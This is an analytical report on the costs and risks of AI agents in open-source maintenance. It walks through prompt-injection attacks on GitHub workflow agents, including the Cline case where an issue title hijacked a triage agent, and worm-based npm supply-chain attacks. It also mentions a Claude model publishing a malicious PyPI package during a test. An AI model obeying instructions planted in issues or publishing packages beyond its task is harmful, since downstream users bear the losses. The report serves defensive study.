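| The same, with a good draft fix | 6 | 17 |
| The same, with a bad draft fix (an hour wasted) | 10 | 10 |

A draft fix saves much less time than checking does. If a third of draft fixes are bad, in line with the rejections that Liu and colleagues found, drafting lowers the average from 9 hours per accepted fix to about 7.3, while checking lowers it from 28 to 9.

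Ruth's own agent does nearly as well as a careful sender in this example, but she has to arrange and perhaps pay for it. Aniszczyk and colleagues write that employers, sponsors, grants or donations sometimes, but not always, cover such costs, and that even experienced users can use up a budget on a single task. GitHub says more than 280,000 maintainers are eligible for free use of its coding assistant Copilot Pro, according to SecurityBrief US.

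In the MDASH pilot, Microsoft and GitHub supplied the model and the researchers. Two working days per project come to 16 hours if one researcher did the checking, or 112 if all seven did. At $100 an hour, that is $1,600 to $11,200 per project. 商傳媒 gives no figure for the model. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) lists its successor at $0.10 per million tokens (pieces of text) read, so reading a billion tokens would cost $100, plus a charge for what the model writes. Reading the same amount would cost $10,000 at the $10 price that TrustList gives for a larger rival. Researchers would account for nearly all the spending with the cheaper model, but the larger one could cost as much as the researchers do.

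The number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour leaves out all of this donated work, so a programme can look very efficient while depending on expensive outsiders. If Microsoft's researchers moved on, Ruth would again spend four hours on each report.

### When saving time raises the expected loss

The measure also leaves out mistakes that nobody notices. If Ruth's agent screens 50 reports, ten of them real, and wrongly dismisses one of the ten, her hours per accepted fix rise only from 10.5 to 10.8, but the vulnerability in that report stays open.

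The problem is worse in code review, because malicious changes are rare and can do enormous damage. Suppose one pull request in 10,000 contains a deliberate backdoor, and merging it would cost downstream users $5 million. Joakim misses 30 per cent of backdoors when he reads carefully, while the agent misses 60 per cent. Joakim values his time at $50 an hour.

| Who reviews | Backdoors missed | Expected loss per pull request | Value of Joakim's time saved |
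|---|---|---|---|
| Joakim, carefully | 30% | $150 | none |
| The agent alone | 60% | $300 | $100 (2 hours) |
| The agent, while Joakim skims and misses 80% | 48% | $240 | $75 (1.5 hours) |
| The agent, and Joakim as carefully as before | 18% | $90 | none |

Leaving the review to the agent saves $100 of Joakim's time but adds $150 to the expected loss. The agent makes looseday safer if he reads as carefully as before, but then it saves him no time. With these numbers, even skimming does more harm than good. Relying on the agent alone would be worthwhile only if it missed fewer than half of backdoors.

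The last two rows assume that Joakim and the agent make unrelated mistakes, which is probably too optimistic. A backdoor that looks like ordinary code may fool both of them, and an attacker with access to the same agent can revise the change until it passes. (Attackers can also try to manipulate the agent itself.)

Joakim is unlikely to discover any of this from experience. He would notice the two hours he saves on every pull request, but he could work on looseday for the rest of his life without receiving a backdoor. An agent that approved everything would be correct on 9,999 of every 10,000 changes. To learn how many backdoors his agent misses, he would have to give it some to review in a private copy of the code and count how many it catches.

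## How can a maintainer's own agent let an attacker in?

Joakim's review agent may miss an attack. An attacker may also be able to make a maintainer's agent carry one out, with only the text of an issue.

### Why an agent obeys strangers

Suppose Ruth sets up an agent to label looseday's new issues. Whenever someone opens an issue, a workflow combines her instructions with that person's text and sends the result to a language model. The model has learned to treat some text as instructions and the rest as material to work on, but it won't always tell them apart reliably. If the issue includes a request to label it "urgent", the model may comply, which would be a harmless example of prompt injection.

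Ruth could tell the agent to ignore any instructions it finds in issues. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider this defense too weak because the model applying the rule also reads the attacker's text.

Better models do help. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on nine models in real GitHub workflows, using throwaway repositories. Attacks through the text of a pull request or issue worked on three of the models. Attacks worked on seven when the software around the model treated a stranger's file as the maintainers' own settings, and the other two models were among the newest. But each attack ran only five times, so one that failed every time against a model could still succeed on up to 43 per cent of attempts.

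The harm depends on what else the agent can do. A wrong label takes up a minute of Ruth's time. An agent is dangerous when it reads strangers' text, can run commands and has direct or indirect access to release credentials. An attacker can use the commands to do whatever the machine allows, and the credentials to reach every downstream user. An agent that doesn't hold the credentials still has indirect access if it can change a file that the release workflow will later use.

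Agents that people use for defence have the same weakness. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, found that when a user asked popular agents to check untrusted code for security problems, attackers could get the agents to run malicious code on the user's machine.

Faulty set-ups are fairly common. Wang and colleagues examined 13,392 workflows that use AI and confirmed that a stranger could exploit 496 of them (3.7 per cent). In 86.5 per cent of these, an attacker could get in through the title or text of an issue. They chose 187 previously unknown cases to report first, but 102 of the repositories involved had no private channel for reporting a flaw.

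### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its makers have celebrated five million installs, mostly of an extension for code editors, and they also publish a command-line version on npm. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to answer new issues and save themselves work. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed within days that it was unsafe. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes several design faults:

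- Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue.
- The workflow copied the issue's title straight into the agent's instructions.
- The agent could run any command on the workflow's machine, which it didn't need for answering issues.
- The workflow shared a cache (files kept to speed up later runs) with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test versions.
- The credentials for nightly versions could also publish ordinary ones.

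The triage workflow had no release credentials, as Willison (2026) notes, so an attacker who took over the agent could not publish anything directly. But they could tamper with the cache, and the nightly workflow would then load the altered files while it held the credentials.

Khan tested the prompt injection on his own copy of the repository, and Claude obeyed every time. His timeline, which quotes Cline's emails to him, runs as follows:

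| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 8 January to 7 February | He tries three more times and gets only a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly releases fail in a suspicious way |
| 9 February | He publishes the flaw. Cline removes the agent and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells him they have working Cline credentials, and he warns Cline |
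| 11 February | Cline says every old token is now invalid |
| 17 February | Someone uses an old token to publish version 2.3.0 on npm |

Cline had deleted the wrong token on 9 February and left the exposed one active. According to the maintainers' security advisory, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), the unauthorised release went up at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and they marked it as deprecated at 11:30 a.m. Its only change was to install a second program, OpenClaw, without asking. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent, and the advisory rates the incident as low severity. The editor extension was unaffected.

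*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release after 14 minutes because it lacked provenance and had come from a user account instead of the usual workflow. That warning did little, if anything, to shorten the eight hours. The release had about 4,000 downloads.

The attacker didn't need to persuade anybody to install it. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, gives 418,545 downloads for the month before, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours, so the package would have had roughly 4,000 anyway. That figure counts downloads, some of which probably came from automated systems, so it doesn't fully support the title of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*.

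### How did the attacker get the token?

Cline has confirmed that somebody used a valid npm token that should have been revoked, but nobody has publicly confirmed how they got it. The nightly failures fit an attack on the cache, and they left the same trace as a tool Khan had published to demonstrate such attacks. The anonymous email a week before the release also suggests that someone had already stolen credentials.

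Khan says it is unclear whether the intruder got in through the triage agent, though he considers that "the most obvious path". SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also describes the theft as unconfirmed, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* uses the word "reportedly". The Hacker News (2026) describes the route through the agent and says "this is exactly what happened". grith goes further, saying the attacker found Khan's test repository and used his method against Cline.

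An attack through the agent is the best available explanation, because that route was open at the right time and gave access to the right token. But the evidence is circumstantial, so the Cline case shows more convincingly that such a route can exist than that somebody used it.

Security companies also disagree about how much harm the release could have done. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install because it can run in the background with access to passwords and files. Plate argues that the release never started the background service. He compares the attack to a prank and sees no need for users to replace their credentials. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) advises users to replace them. The advisory describes a single change, which fits Plate's reading better, but following Snyk's advice was sensible for users who didn't yet know that.

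This kind of attack doesn't require an agent. Snyk points to a similar one on the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, which used an ordinary workflow with bad settings. At Cline, the agent gave anyone who could write an issue an easy way in. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) reported a similar path from an issue-labelling agent to the releases of OpenAI's coding agent.

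### What the agent saves and what it risks

Ruth might still want a triage agent. Suppose that looseday is as popular as Cline's command-line tool, and that she sets up an agent with the same faults. In this example only the number of downloads is measured:

- The agent saves ten minutes on each of 30 issues a month, or 60 hours a year (assumed). At $50 an hour (assumed), that is worth $3,000.
- The chance that somebody uses the agent to publish a bad version is 1 per cent a year (assumed).
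- The bad version has 4,000 downloads before the maintainers stop it (measured at Cline).
- Each download costs a downstream user $25 if the version is harmless, for half an hour's tidying up, or $500 if it steals passwords and keys (both assumed).
- Ruth and Joakim spend 40 hours clearing up, worth $2,000 (assumed).

| | Harmless version | Version that steals credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to downstream users | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
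| Loss to the maintainers | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss per year, everyone | $1,020 | $20,020 |
| Expected loss per year, maintainers only | $20 | $20 |
| Value of maintainers' time saved per year | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The agent would be worth having if every attacker were as restrained as the one at Cline, but if attackers steal credentials, it costs everyone together nearly seven times what it saves. Ruth and Joakim have a net gain of $2,980 in both cases, because downstream users bear 98 to 99.9 per cent of the loss. Those users never chose the agent, and most wouldn't know that looseday had one.

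The result depends heavily on the assumed 1 per cent annual chance of compromise, which nobody has measured. Wang and colleagues' 3.7 per cent is the share of AI workflows with an exploitable fault, and a fault may go unexploited for years. A more useful figure is the chance of compromise above which the agent does more harm than good. With credential theft, and counting everyone's losses, that threshold is 0.15 per cent a year, or about one compromise in 670 years. Counting only the maintainers' losses, it is three compromises every two years.

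The example leaves out some gains and losses. Users gain if Ruth answers their issues faster. Ruth would probably lose sleep and some reputation as well as 40 hours. One download by a company's build system can put the bad version into a product with many more users.

### What the safeguards cost

Ruth can use an agent with a safer set-up than Cline's. The table lists the main safeguards and whether each would have stopped the attack on Cline, assuming the attacker did get in through the agent.

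| Safeguard | Price | Would it have worked at Cline? |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the agent can change in the repository | A person or script makes the changes | No, Cline already had limits |
| Not letting the agent run commands | It can't reproduce bugs | Yes |
| Keeping release credentials out of the agent's workflow | Very little | No, there were none in it |
| Not using a shared cache for releases | A few minutes per build | Yes |
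| Separate packages and credentials for nightly versions | Testers install a different package | Partly, by protecting ordinary versions |
| A person approving each run or command | Part of the time saved | Only if the person spotted the trick |
| Revoking exposed tokens promptly | Some careful checking | Yes, however the thief got the token |

Cline had taken two of the standard precautions by restricting the agent's permissions in the repository and keeping release credentials away from it. Neither helped, because the agent could run commands and its workflow shared a cache with another workflow that held credentials.

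An agent with read-only access can't change the repository, but it may still be able to run a stranger's code on the machine it is using. Taking away its ability to run commands prevents this, but also stops it from reproducing reported bugs, which is one of the more useful things an agent can do. Ruth could have one agent label issues without running commands, and another reproduce bugs on a separate machine with no credentials or shared files.

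Read access can be harmful too. Levi reports in *GitLost* that a public issue could make GitHub's own Agentic Workflows leak material from an organisation's private repositories. An agent that only writes text can also be dangerous if a script uses its answer without checking it. Wang and colleagues found this weakness in 84.5 per cent of the exploitable cases they confirmed. They recommend accepting only answers from a fixed list, which has almost no downside for Ruth if she only wants labels.

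Of the measures in the table, the separate cache offers the most protection relative to its drawbacks. Khan advises against using caches in any workflow that has access to release credentials. The nightly build would then take a few minutes longer, but probably no maintainer would be waiting for it at that hour.

Isbarov and colleagues measured the trade-off between safety and usefulness for agents that review pull requests. They tried each safeguard against nine attacks that all worked without it, and against five ordinary review tasks:

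| Safeguards | Attacks that still worked | Ordinary tasks still done |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Not leaving GitHub's access token on the machine | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Both, and removing text files that could pass for the agent's settings | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| All of these, and refusing authors who aren't on a trusted list | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

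The right-hand column is only a rough guide because it is based on five tasks. But it makes sense that some protection requires no sacrifice while the last bit requires a large one. A trusted list would suit a project whose contributors mostly know each other. It would defeat the purpose of an issue-triage agent, since strangers write many of the issues.

**Human approval** takes time on every issue. If Ruth spent two minutes reading each one before letting the agent start, she would use up 12 of the 60 hours it saves her in a year, and those 12 hours are worth $600. Even if this removed the risk completely, it would cut her own expected loss by only $20. In the credential-theft example, it would cut the total expected loss for everyone, including her, by $20,020, so she should do it, but almost all of the benefit would go to other people.

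Requiring a maintainer's approval for each run probably wouldn't remove the risk completely. Isbarov and colleagues point out that once a maintainer approves a run, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step. The AI Now Institute warns of "prompt fatigue", in which busy developers stop considering what they approve. After 200 harmless issues, Ruth might well approve the 201st without checking it.

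Approval also has to cover every way of publishing. Cline told Khan that its production releases already needed a maintainer's approval, but the thief could use the token to publish directly to npm. Plate infers from npm's records that Cline had turned on trusted publishing without turning off publishing by token, though the advisory reads more as if Cline adopted it after the incident. In either case, the old token still worked.

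**Revoking the token** would have stopped the release on 17 February, however the thief had obtained the token. Cline tried to revoke it on 9 February and received Khan's second warning a day later. To replace a credential, a maintainer creates a new one, moves the workflows over to it and deletes the old one. A mistake in the last step is hard to notice because releases carry on as normal. Ruth should therefore try the old token herself and check that the registry refuses it before she tells anyone that the danger is over.

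## What do attacks on package registries show about attackers' costs?

The thief at Cline probably got in through an agent, but most recent attacks on package registries didn't require the attacker or the victim to use one. The methods those attackers chose give a good idea of which routes take little effort.

### Nine attacks

| Attack | Way in | Reach | Time until someone noticed | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
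| XZ Utils, early 2024 | A fake contributor became a maintainer | Mostly test versions of Linux systems | About five weeks | None needed |
| tj-actions, March 2025 | A token stolen from another project | A tool that 23,000 repositories used | About a day | None needed |
| nx, August 2025 | A command hidden in a pull request's title | Over 5,000 private repositories made public | Hours | The malware used victims' AI assistants |
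| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Stolen npm credentials | Hundreds of packages | About a day | None needed to spread |
| Second Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Stolen npm credentials | 492 to 1,000 packages | Three days | None needed to spread |
| Trivy, February to March 2026 | An unsafe workflow, then tokens that still worked after the clean-up | 76 of 77 version tags, then two PyPI packages | Unclear | None needed |
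| prt-scan, March to April 2026 | Pull requests that set off unsafe workflows | Hundreds of pull requests, successes unclear | Unclear | Probably wrote the pull requests |
| elementary-data, April 2026 | A command hidden in a comment | One PyPI package and a container image | Unclear | None needed |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | One maintainer's GitHub account | 444 packages | Minutes | None needed to spread |

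Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. The range for its second outbreak comes from BeyondMachines' *Massive NPM supply chain attack dubbed Shai Hulud 2 actively exploiting packages* (2025), which found that sources disagreed.

Attacks have continued since ChainDrop. In September, attackers put credential-stealing code into npm and PyPI packages from MemTensor, which makes memory software for AI agents, according to *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026). On 9 November, Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck* (2026) reported that attackers had again used compromised maintainer accounts to publish a backdoor.

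### What scripts did

CI workflows often fetch tools from other people's repositories. They usually identify a tool by its tag, a label such as "v1" that the owner can move to newer code. In late 2024 an attacker sent a malicious pull request to the spotbugs project, whose workflow ran the code and exposed a maintainer's access token. Four months later the attacker used that token to reach tj-actions through other compromises, and moved the tags of a tool used by 23,000 repositories to malicious code. Workflows that then fetched the tool printed their secrets into their logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

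Trivy, a security scanner, had a similarly unsafe workflow. After the first break-in, its makers replaced their credentials, but not all at once. Three weeks later, the same attacker used leftover tokens to move almost all of Trivy's tags. PyPI (2026) traces malicious releases of two Python packages, LiteLLM and telnyx, to a token exposed through Trivy, so the attacker didn't have to break into either project separately.

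The attack on elementary-data, a Python package for monitoring data, needed even less preparation. The attacker used a two-day-old GitHub account to comment on an old pull request. A workflow pasted the comment into a command line, which ran part of it as a command, and ten minutes later a malicious version was on PyPI. Snyk points out that the attacker never needed write access to the repository. A free scanning tool had flagged the workflow as dangerous three weeks earlier, so even finding the target may have taken almost no effort.

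### What AI did

Some attackers do use AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* that Amazon believes generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like. TeamPCP, the group associated with Shai-Hulud, published the worm's source code in May 2026. AI Shield Daily (2026) quotes its release note: "Is it vibe coded? Yes. Does it work? Let results speak." (Vibe coding means letting an AI write a program without checking it closely.) A criminal group's boast isn't strong evidence, and even if it is true, AI helped write the worm but played no part in spreading it from one package to the next.

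An agent can also publish malware by itself, though the clearest case was an accident. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) describes how a Claude model published a malicious package to PyPI during a test of its hacking abilities. Within an hour, the package had run on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner.

Attackers have also used AI tools found on victims' machines. The malicious versions of nx, a tool for building JavaScript programs, looked for AI coding assistants and used them to help find things worth stealing. The ChainDrop worm left files in repositories that were meant to restart it when a developer opened the folder in the code editor VS Code or began a session with the coding agent Claude Code. The files didn't need an AI model to work, because both programs can run a start-up command. Unit 42 (2026), a research team at the security company Palo Alto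 Networks, analyzed a sample in which the Claude Code version failed because it looked for the worm in the wrong folder.

None of the largest worms needed AI to spread, because an ordinary script can add the same files to every package that an attacker can publish with a stolen token.

### ChainDrop

The package keyv stores data temporarily so that programs can fetch it again quickly. Few developers choose keyv themselves, but many get it through ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, which depends on it through two other packages. One maintainer looked after keyv and a family of related packages.

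On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over that maintainer's GitHub account. Nobody had established how the attacker did it by the time Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) was published. The timeline comes mainly from Likhith's *ChainDrop npm Worm* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:02 | The attacker adds the worm to keyv's repository |
| 09:35 | keyv's own workflow publishes version 6.0.0 with the worm inside |
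| 09:38 | The first poisoned package from an unrelated publisher appears |
| 10:09 to 10:14 | Nine more of the maintainer's packages follow |
| 10:17 | Someone raises the first public alarm |
| 10:28 | The maintainer's eleventh poisoned package appears |
| 10:39 | npm starts removing poisoned versions |
| About 11:15 | npm makes an older keyv the default again |
| 13:20 | The worm has reached 433 further packages |

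The attacker had clearly studied how keyv makes its releases. The first change altered a setting so that npm would offer version 6.0.0 as the latest, and added a fake test asserting that the malicious script belonged there. The attacker deleted the test 21 minutes later. The project's real workflow then published the release through trusted publishing, with valid provenance. An agent could have helped with this preparation, but nothing in the published analyses shows that one did.

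After that the worm could spread without the attacker's help:

1. Someone installs a poisoned package, and npm automatically runs a script inside it.
2. The script downloads a legitimate program called Bun and uses it to run the worm.
3. The worm collects passwords, cloud keys and tokens, including any it finds in the memory of a running CI workflow.
4. If it finds a suitable npm token, it lists every package that the token can publish.
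5. It downloads each package, adds itself, raises the version number and publishes the result.
6. Someone installs one of those packages, and the process starts again.

The original code in each package still worked, so a developer would have noticed nothing odd. Microsoft found that many malicious versions had no matching change in the project's public repository, because the worm had altered the finished package directly. Reviewing those repositories would not have revealed the malicious code.

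The fourth step was the main obstacle. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), the worm used a token only if the token could publish without a second login check. Companies often create such tokens so that their workflows can publish at night, when nobody is there to approve the release.

The attacker compromised the first unrelated package three minutes after keyv's release. An automated build could have installed keyv and leaked a token in that time, but the attacker might also have stolen the token earlier. Unit 42 found public repositories, dating back to May, that showed signs of the worm.

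Defenders noticed quickly too. Elastic's monitoring tool sent an alert at about 5:39 a.m. US Eastern time. The company writes "EST", but if it meant daylight time, the alert came at 09:39 UTC, four minutes after the first release. The alert didn't cancel the tokens that the worm had already found, and the worm still spread for more than three and a half hours, at an average of about two packages a minute.

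The worm also complicated cleanup. Likhith and Marinho (2026) warned in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that it installs a watcher that checks a stolen GitHub token every minute and runs an unknown command once the token stops working. Marinho therefore advised people to disconnect the machine and remove the watcher before revoking anything. Unit 42 found the watcher's installer in its sample but no code that would start it. If Unit 42 is right, the watcher may never have run on most machines, but a careful company still had to check for it before it could safely revoke the token, which is usually the first step.

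### 400 packages or 2,200?

News reports and security companies gave very different figures for ChainDrop, mostly because they were counting different things.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 444 | Packages with at least one poisoned version |
| 1,381 | Poisoned versions, in an early count by the security company Aikido |
| 2,212 | Poisoned versions, in Likhith's count at 18:10 UTC |
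| 453 | Public repositories that matched the worm's method of storing stolen data |
| Over 2 billion | Monthly downloads of the affected packages, in all versions |

The worm often republished a package's old versions along with the newest. Likhith counted 2,201 poisoned versions across 433 packages in the second wave, or about five per package. IT Pro correctly gives Aikido's figures as 444 packages and 1,381 versions, and CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) also refers to more than 1,300 versions. But TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, gives the number of versions as the number of packages. Chainguard cites a range from roughly 400 to over 2,200 "packages and artifacts", which seems to combine the two measures.

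The download figure is even easier to misread. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports how popular the packages normally are, which is weak evidence of how many people installed the worm. People download keyv about 154 million times a week, or roughly 1.5 million times in the 100 minutes before npm restored the older version. Most of those downloads were probably of older versions, because programs by convention don't update automatically from version 5 of a package to version 6. The new first number warns that something may break.

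Likhith's company, StepSecurity, monitors many public CI workflows. To find machines that had run the worm, it searched about 44,000 workflow runs from an eight-hour period for contact with the worm's server. It found 15, of which five were its own tests and ten came from Backstage, an open-source tool for building developer websites. The Backstage workflows held no lasting secrets, and Likhith found no evidence that the project had lost any credentials. Projects that use a security monitor may be more careful than most, so the share elsewhere could be higher. Unit 42 separately saw the worm run in ten of the environments it watches.

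### Spreading the cost of one break-in

Unit 42 also looked at the spending of the attacker, who registered three web domains in May and received about 0.018 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth $54 at an assumed $3,000 per ether. The worm itself was free. According to Dataminr (2026), TeamPCP's source code appeared online on 12 May with a contest offering $1,000 for supply-chain attacks. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* reported that other people were already modifying the code. Nobody has established whether TeamPCP or a copycat ran ChainDrop.

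The expensive part was therefore probably the attacker's own time: getting into the maintainer's account, studying the release process and adapting the worm. If F is the cost of all that, m is the extra cost of each poisoned package, and n is the number of packages, then

average cost per package = F ÷ n + m

With a worm, m is close to zero. Suppose F was $20,000 (an invented figure). An attacker who poisoned only keyv would have spent all of it on one package. Spread across the maintainer's eleven packages, the cost would have been about $1,800 each, and across all 444, about $45 each.

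The worm didn't have to steal a separate token for each of the 433 further packages. Organisations on npm usually publish under a shared name, called a scope, and 14 scopes contained 407 of these packages. The four largest scopes contained 335, and one company, ServiceTitan, had 141. A token that can publish 141 packages is much more useful for spreading a worm than a token for one famous package. If Ruth's token covers only looseday, stealing it gives the worm one more package, however she stores it.

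Whether a worm keeps growing depends on how many new packages it poisons for each one it already has. Suppose that 50 machines install each poisoned package before npm removes it, one machine in 100 holds a suitable token, and each token covers ten new packages. Then every poisoned package leads to

50 × 0.01 × 10 = 5 more

Starting from 11 packages, the next three rounds add 55, 275 and 1,375. If only one machine in 1,000 holds a suitable token, each package leads to half a package on average, and the worm dies out after adding about 11. The attacker's skill and spending are the same in both cases. (A real worm would also run out of new publishers to infect.)

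A company that removes such tokens therefore protects other people's packages as well as its own, but it then has to find someone to approve its releases.

Attackers don't always need a worm to spread the work of one attack across many packages. In June 2026 an attacker took 45 minutes to republish 141 packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, with the same malicious dependency added to each. The attacker had put that dependency, a copy of a popular date library, on npm the day before, according to Makari in *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* that attackers put backdoors into 32 packages in Red Hat's official npm scope the same month.

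Attackers can also reuse their tools. Chainguard counts ChainDrop as the third wave of attacks in 2026 from the same toolkit, after one in April and one in May. In the May wave, an attacker published 639 malicious versions of the @antv packages in an hour. According to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026), somebody published four packages in September containing exactly the same worm, without disguising it, and they got past the malware scanner that npm had introduced in the meantime.

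AI could still make these attacks cheaper by lowering F, since an agent can study a release workflow, write a convincing phishing message or adapt published malware. It can do little about m, which was already close to zero. A lower F would matter most to people who couldn't previously manage the first break-in. SecurityWeek makes a similar point about TeamPCP's release of the source code, which gave less skilled attackers a sophisticated worm. If such attacks increased, it would therefore be hard to tell whether AI or the free source code was the cause.

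ChainDrop's earnings are unknown. Dataminr reports that TeamPCP passed credentials from earlier attacks to a ransomware operation and an extortion group, so the profit from a stolen credential may come months later and go to someone else. This makes expected profit hard to calculate, even for an attack with a minute-by-minute record.

### The price of patience

In late 2021, an attacker using the name Jia Tan began sending patches to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. The attacker did useful work for more than two years and became a maintainer. Other accounts, probably fakes, had urged the project's tired founder to accept more help. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker access to a great many servers. An engineer found it by accident about five weeks later, while investigating why logins had become slightly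 slow. Many people suspect a government, partly because few criminals would wait more than two years.

In February 2026 an account called Kai Gritun made it seem that such trust might now be much easier to build. It emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB, and introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent looking for "high-impact projects" to help, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). Its GitHub profile, created on 1 February, didn't mention that it was an agent.

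| | Jia Tan | Kai Gritun | prt-scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Over two years | Days | Six weeks |
| Approach | Steady work on one project | 103 pull requests to 95 repositories | Hundreds of pull requests from throwaway accounts |
| Result | Authority to publish releases | 23 commits in 22 projects | Code ran in unsafe workflows |
| Shown to be malicious? | Yes | No | Yes |

Kai Gritun's accepted changes were harmless and had passed human review. The account also advertised paid help with OpenClaw, the agent that the intruder at Cline installed, so it may just have wanted customers. Socket, the security company where Lawson works, warned of "reputation farming", in which an agent quickly builds a record of accepted work and uses it to seem trustworthy. Socket considered it almost irrelevant whether this agent had malicious instructions. That is fair in a warning about what others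 might do, but the agent's instructions matter a great deal when judging what attackers actually do. The case shows that an agent can get patches accepted in 22 projects, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used this method to attack them.

Kai Gritun had a few patches accepted, but none of the 22 projects is reported to have given the account the right to approve changes or publish releases, which Jia Tan had. Maintainers decide how quickly to trust someone, so an agent can't shorten a two-year wait by working faster.

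An attacker using AI agents can, however, try to earn maintainers' trust in many projects at once. Suppose a fake contributor has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a maintainer within two years. A person who can keep up only one fake identity will probably fail. An attacker whose agents run 100, each in a different project, has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. This assumes that the attempts are independent, so it overstates the attacker's chances if a maintainer who exposes one account helps others to recognise the rest. The attacker also can't choose which project accepts them.

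The people behind prt-scan looked for repositories whose workflows ran strangers' code with access to secrets, and sent many of them pull requests with plausible changes in the repository's programming language. Opening a pull request was enough to start the workflow, so nobody had to trust the sender or merge anything. AI probably wrote the changes, though templates might have been enough for simple ones. If a pull request costs 50 cents to generate and a stolen release credential is worth $1,000, the campaign breaks even when one in 2,000 attempts succeeds.

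ChainDrop suggests why attackers might not spend years earning a project's trust. By stealing a maintainer's account, the attacker immediately gained the authority that Jia Tan had taken more than two years to earn, and published a poisoned release 33 minutes after the first change. The two methods aren't full substitutes, since the XZ backdoor was meant to stay hidden for years, while defenders saw ChainDrop within minutes. An attacker who only wants to collect passwords can accept quick detection, but a spy who wants lasting access to particular servers probably can't. Cheap simulated contributors would be most useful to the spy.

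### Invented package names

Attackers have long registered misspellings of popular package names, hoping that somebody will type one by mistake. AI has also made a new version of this attack possible, because coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker who registers one of those names can infect people who later follow the same advice.

In 2025 Joseph Spracklen and colleagues published a test of 16 models in which about a fifth of the recommended packages did not exist. The rate was about 5 per cent for commercial models and 22 per cent for openly available ones. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43 per cent of the invented names appeared in all ten repetitions, so an attacker could work out which ones to register.

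Those models are long out of date, and an agent can now look a package up before installing it. But checking only that the package exists isn't enough, because an attacker may already have created it. Registering a name is free, but the attacker then has to wait for a model to recommend the package and a user to agree, whereas someone who takes over keyv gets its existing users immediately. That may be why none of the nine attacks in the table relied on an invented name.

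### What malware counts measure

Security companies that scan package registries publish totals of the malicious packages they find. Sonatype logged more than 500,000 in the year to autumn 2024, and Cisco Talos cites a 69 per cent rise in GitHub's malware advisories in 2025. Such figures don't measure harm, because a package counts once whether it steals from a million people or nobody installs it, but people often cite them as evidence that attacks are getting out of hand.

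Spam can dominate these totals. In November 2025, Infosecurity Magazine reported that a worm called IndonesianFoods had published 44,000 malicious packages on npm. Most were junk, apparently meant to earn cryptocurrency rewards, and they didn't steal credentials. By contrast, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign that had published eight malicious packages since August 2023.

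| Campaign | Packages | What is known about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| IndonesianFoods | 44,000 | Mostly spam |
| Arghire's example | 8 | 40,000 downloads of malware |
| ChainDrop | 444 | Credential theft through widely used packages |
| Cline | 1 | About 4,000 downloads, one unwanted program |

IndonesianFoods accounts for 99 per cent of the packages in these four campaigns. Judged by package count, a year without it would look like a great success for defenders, even if ChainDrop had happened that year.

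The counts also miss real malware. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that some of the packages in Arghire's example had no advisory, so tools and totals that rely on advisories would have missed them.

Better detection also raises the count of malware found. On a Friday afternoon, Desimone, a researcher at Elastic, built a prototype that used AI to read the changes between package versions. It caught the compromise of Axios, a popular JavaScript package. If many companies start using such tools, they will find more malware even when attackers publish no more than before.

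The totals are still useful as a measure of attempts. Someone who can publish 44,000 packages for a small reward on each must be spending almost nothing per package, so registries can't rely on the effort of publishing to keep malware out. To measure harm, researchers would have to count the machines that ran the malicious code and the stolen credentials that someone later used. Registries can count downloads, but they can't see either of those.

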